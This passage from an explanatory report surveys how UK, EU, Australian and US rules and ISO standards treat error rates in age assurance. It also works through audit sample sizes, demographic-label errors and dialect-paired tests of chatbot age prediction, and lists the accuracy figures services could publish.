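The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection authority, takes the same flexible approach as Ofcom. PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance* quotes both regulators as wanting checks that are necessary, proportionate to the risk and compliant with data-protection law. The ICO's code on services for children sets no acceptable error rate, as Stewart and colleagues point out, and no maximum gap between demographic groups.

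The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, also sets neither limit. According to *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026), the Board's February 2025 statement describes a system in which an outside company checks a person's age and issues a token. The service learns that the person is old enough, but not their date of birth. This protects privacy, but the service can't tell from the token whether the outside company makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

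The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines recommend age checks that are accurate and non-discriminatory, but again set no numerical threshold. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would extend age checks to AI services. Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, reports that the act would rely in the long term on digital identity wallets. A wallet based on official records should misjudge few people's ages, so the main inequality would be in who can get one.

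### Australia and the United States

Australia has barred under-16s from nine named social media platforms since December 10, 2025. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" but sets no maximum error rate and no limit on how much error rates can differ between demographic groups. According to Rijo, Meta reported removing 756,000 accounts by the end of June 2026. That total doesn't show how many of the account holders were 16 or older, how many under-16s Meta missed, or which demographic groups these users belonged to.

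COPPA, the US federal children's privacy law, protects children under 13 but sets no acceptable error rate for identifying them. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in October 2025, proposed requiring chatbot companies to verify every user's age, but it also set no numerical limit on errors.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, signed that same month, requires break reminders and limits on sexual material for users whom the operator *knows* to be minors. It sets no accuracy standard for identifying minors, so those the operator misses may get no benefit from these provisions. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which a trade group soon challenged in court, lets businesses choose between estimating users' ages and applying child-level protections to everyone. Stewart and colleagues found that this law doesn't specify an acceptable error rate either.

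Other state laws move the age check from the service to the device. According to Ma and colleagues, Texas requires app stores to verify ages and obtain parental consent, and by 2027 California will require operating systems to send apps a user's age bracket. A chatbot could use this information instead of guessing a user's age, but it would repeat any errors in it. Neither law limits the error rate or how much it can differ between demographic groups.

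### International standards

ISO/IEC 27566 is the main international standard for age assurance. Part 1, published in December 2025, defines the methods and the roles of the organisations involved, but leaves the requirement to whoever makes the policy. McConvey (2026) reports in *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis* that Part 3 entered public draft in September 2026 and offers guidance for comparing systems that verify, estimate or infer age. The guidance is meant to help people measure systems, not to set a pass mark.

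Companies can also seek certification. The Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), which ran the Australian trial, has published requirements for assessing whether a system conforms to Part 1 (McConvey, 2026, *ACCS publishes conformity assessment requirements for age assurance standard*). Such a certificate is useful to a buyer but does not replace error rates. Ofcom similarly accepts certification as evidence of compliance, but does not treat certified systems as automatically compliant.

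### How many people an audit needs

Suppose that a system misses 2% of minors in one group and 5% in another. To detect that difference, an auditor needs enough minors of known age in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two missed-minor rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference between p₁ and p₂ (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 minors per group. Two sexes and six regions make 12 groups, so testing one age would take about 7,000 minors, and testing every age from 13 to 17 would take about 35,000.

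With 316 minors per group, the size of the smallest group of 17-year-olds in NIST's 2024 results, an audit would have only about a 54% chance of detecting the difference. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small audit is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

The number also depends on what the auditor wants to establish:

| Aim | Minors per group | Total for 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
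| Tell 2% from 5% in one comparison | 585 | 7,000 |
| Tell 2% from 5%, allowing for all 66 possible comparisons | 1,320 | 16,000 |
| Tell 2% from 3% in one comparison | 3,800 | 46,000 |
| Show that a group with a true rate of 2% is below a 5% ceiling | 250 | 3,000 |

The second row matters because 12 groups form 66 pairs. Even if all the groups had the same true rate, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms on average. The last row shows a practical advantage of the ceiling recommended in the previous section, since checking each group against a limit takes fewer than half as many people as comparing it with another group.

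These numbers refer to people, not photographs or conversations, because an auditor learns much less from ten selfies of one teenager than from one selfie each of ten teenagers. Auditors also need to test adults, mostly in their late teens and early twenties, to measure the misflag rate.

### Volunteers and inferred group labels

Many services don't know their users' race, so the most reliable way to test for bias is to recruit a panel of volunteers, with parental consent for minors, who prove their age and describe their own sex, ethnicity and dialect. For a system like ChatGPT's, volunteers could let the company run its age prediction on their existing accounts and send the results to the auditor. The company should run the prediction as if each teenager had claimed to be an adult, because teenagers who state their real age get the safeguards anyway.

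Volunteers may not be typical, because families who distrust technology companies are less likely to take part. Children are also hard to recruit. The UK government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* describes a shortage of representative face images, especially of children, and attributes it to ethical, legal and financial obstacles.

An auditor can instead use software to guess each person's group from a face, a name or a writing style. This avoids asking people about their race, but it adds another set of errors. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) reports that FairFace, the most widely used tool for faces, sorts people into four ethnic groups with 88% accuracy on one test collection.

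Wrong labels can hide inequality. Suppose 80% of minors belong to group A and 20% to group B, and the system misses 2% of A and 5% of B. If the labels are right for 88% of each group, then out of every 1,000 minors the software assigns 272 to group B, and 96 of those really belong to A. The measured missed-minor rate for B is:

(176 × 5% + 96 × 2%) / 272 = 3.9%

The measured rate for A is 2.1%, so the gap appears to be 1.8 percentage points instead of 3. The smaller group's rate changes most because many of the people labelled as its members belong to the larger group.

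If the auditor knows how often the software confuses the groups, they can estimate the true rates. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues show that this correction removes the bias in large samples but makes the result less precise. In this example, the variance could increase up to 1.7 times, so the audit might need up to 1.7 times as many people. If the labels were right only 60% of the time, the factor could reach 25.

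The correction also assumes that, within a group, mislabeled people are as likely to be missed as correctly labeled people. This is doubtful for text. Software that infers race from dialect will tend to label Black teenagers who write in standard English as white. If dialect also affects the age guess, those teenagers will have a different missed-minor rate from Black teenagers who write in African American English (AAE), and the corrected figures will still be wrong. Inferred labels are adequate for a first search for large gaps, but confirming those gaps requires a panel.

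### Testing dialect with paired texts

An auditor can test the effect of dialect without knowing any user's race. Writers of known age supply messages, and people fluent in both African American English and standard English write a version of each message in each dialect. The system then estimates the writer's age from both versions. Since the writer and the meaning are the same, a consistent difference between the estimates must come from the wording.

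Only the pairs in which the decision changes are informative. If b is the number of minors missed only in AAE and c the number missed only in standard English, the auditor can calculate:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the system misses 5% of minors in AAE and 2% in standard English, including 1% whom it misses in both. Testing about 435 writers in both dialects would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a typical result would be b = 17 and c = 4, which gives a value of 8.0. Testing each dialect on a separate group would take about 1,170 people in total.

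Rewriting a message can change the age guess for reasons unrelated to dialect, so the auditor should include a second version in the same dialect to see how often rewording alone changes the decision. Fluent speakers should check that each version sounds natural and keeps age clues such as a mention of homework. Running the same test on adults' messages would show whether dialect affects how often adults are wrongly flagged as minors.

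ChatGPT predicts age per account, so testing single messages isn't enough. Testers would need pairs of accounts, one in each dialect, that discuss the same topics at the same hours for longer than the two weeks OpenAI says a prediction can take. This would isolate only the effect of dialect. Real AAE speakers may also differ from other users in their topics or hours, so paired accounts complement a panel but can't replace it.

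### One system, several verdicts

A company can make the same result look fair or unfair by choosing how to express it. In July 2025 Yoti reported that its software correctly estimated 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 21, with the share varying by 0.7 percentage points across three skin-tone bands. Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline* quotes the company calling this "no discernable bias".

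The software therefore missed 0.7% of these teenagers overall. Rates of 0.4%, 0.6% and 1.1% in the three bands would fit both of Yoti's figures. Teenagers in the band with the highest rate would then be nearly three times as likely to be missed as those in the band with the lowest, although the share correctly identified would differ by less than 1%. With rates this low, the small absolute gap seems a better guide to harm than the ratio, but readers can judge that only if Yoti publishes the rate for each band.

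Face recognition has the same problem as age estimation. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports on research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. An auditor should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results and publish the underlying rates alongside it.

### What a service should publish

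Current disclosure rules focus on methods. In its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, Ofcom tells pornography services to publish a summary of which age checks they use and how. Ofcom and the ICO have also commissioned ACCS's *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, a study of whether it is feasible to develop a method for measuring the accuracy or effectiveness of age checks across different services.

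For an outsider to judge whether protection is equal, a service would need to publish:

- the missed-minor rate and misflag rate for each group at each year of age, with the number of people tested
- the cut-off, the version of the system and the date of the test
- how often the system gives no answer for each group, and which settings those users receive
- the share of people who get a wrong result after all the attempts the service allows, as well as the share per attempt
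- how many misflagged adults in each group start the correction process, pass, fail or give up, and how long it takes

The date matters because a system can change without notice. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's audio model during the speech study. Stewart and colleagues recommend treating certification as temporary and repeating tests on a schedule.

The service should publish these figures itself, even if it buys its age check from a supplier. The supplier may know how often its software misjudges a user's age from their face, but only the service knows which settings the user then got and whether anyone corrected the mistake. Ma and colleagues found that research on age assurance rarely identifies who is responsible when a system wrongly excludes a child, or what the child can do about it.

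### Reasons for keeping the figures private

Some services may have no figures to publish because they don't record race and their suppliers did the testing. Collecting ethnicity data also creates a privacy risk, and European data-protection law gives such data special protection. That risk is a good reason not to ask every user about their race, but a voluntary panel would avoid most of it.

A company might also worry that publication would help teenagers evade the check. That is a good reason to keep the exact signals and their weights secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold error rates. A 16-year-old who learns that the system misses 5% of girls her age still doesn't know how to get past it. Publishing the cut-off is riskier if users can see their estimated age and try again, but limiting the number of attempts reduces that risk.

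Another objection is that models change so often, any figure would soon be out of date. Services could address this by dating each result and repeating the test after major changes, though this would take extra work. Small groups are a more serious problem, because a rate based on a few dozen teenagers could mislead readers or even identify someone. In those cases, a service can combine neighbouring ages and say so.

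The strongest commercial reason not to publish is probably that the first company to do so would look worse than competitors that published nothing, and might give people evidence for a discrimination claim. Voluntary disclosures are therefore likely to come mostly from companies with good results. A rule requiring every large service to publish the same figures would remove the disadvantage of going first, even if regulators still hadn't agreed on a maximum gap.
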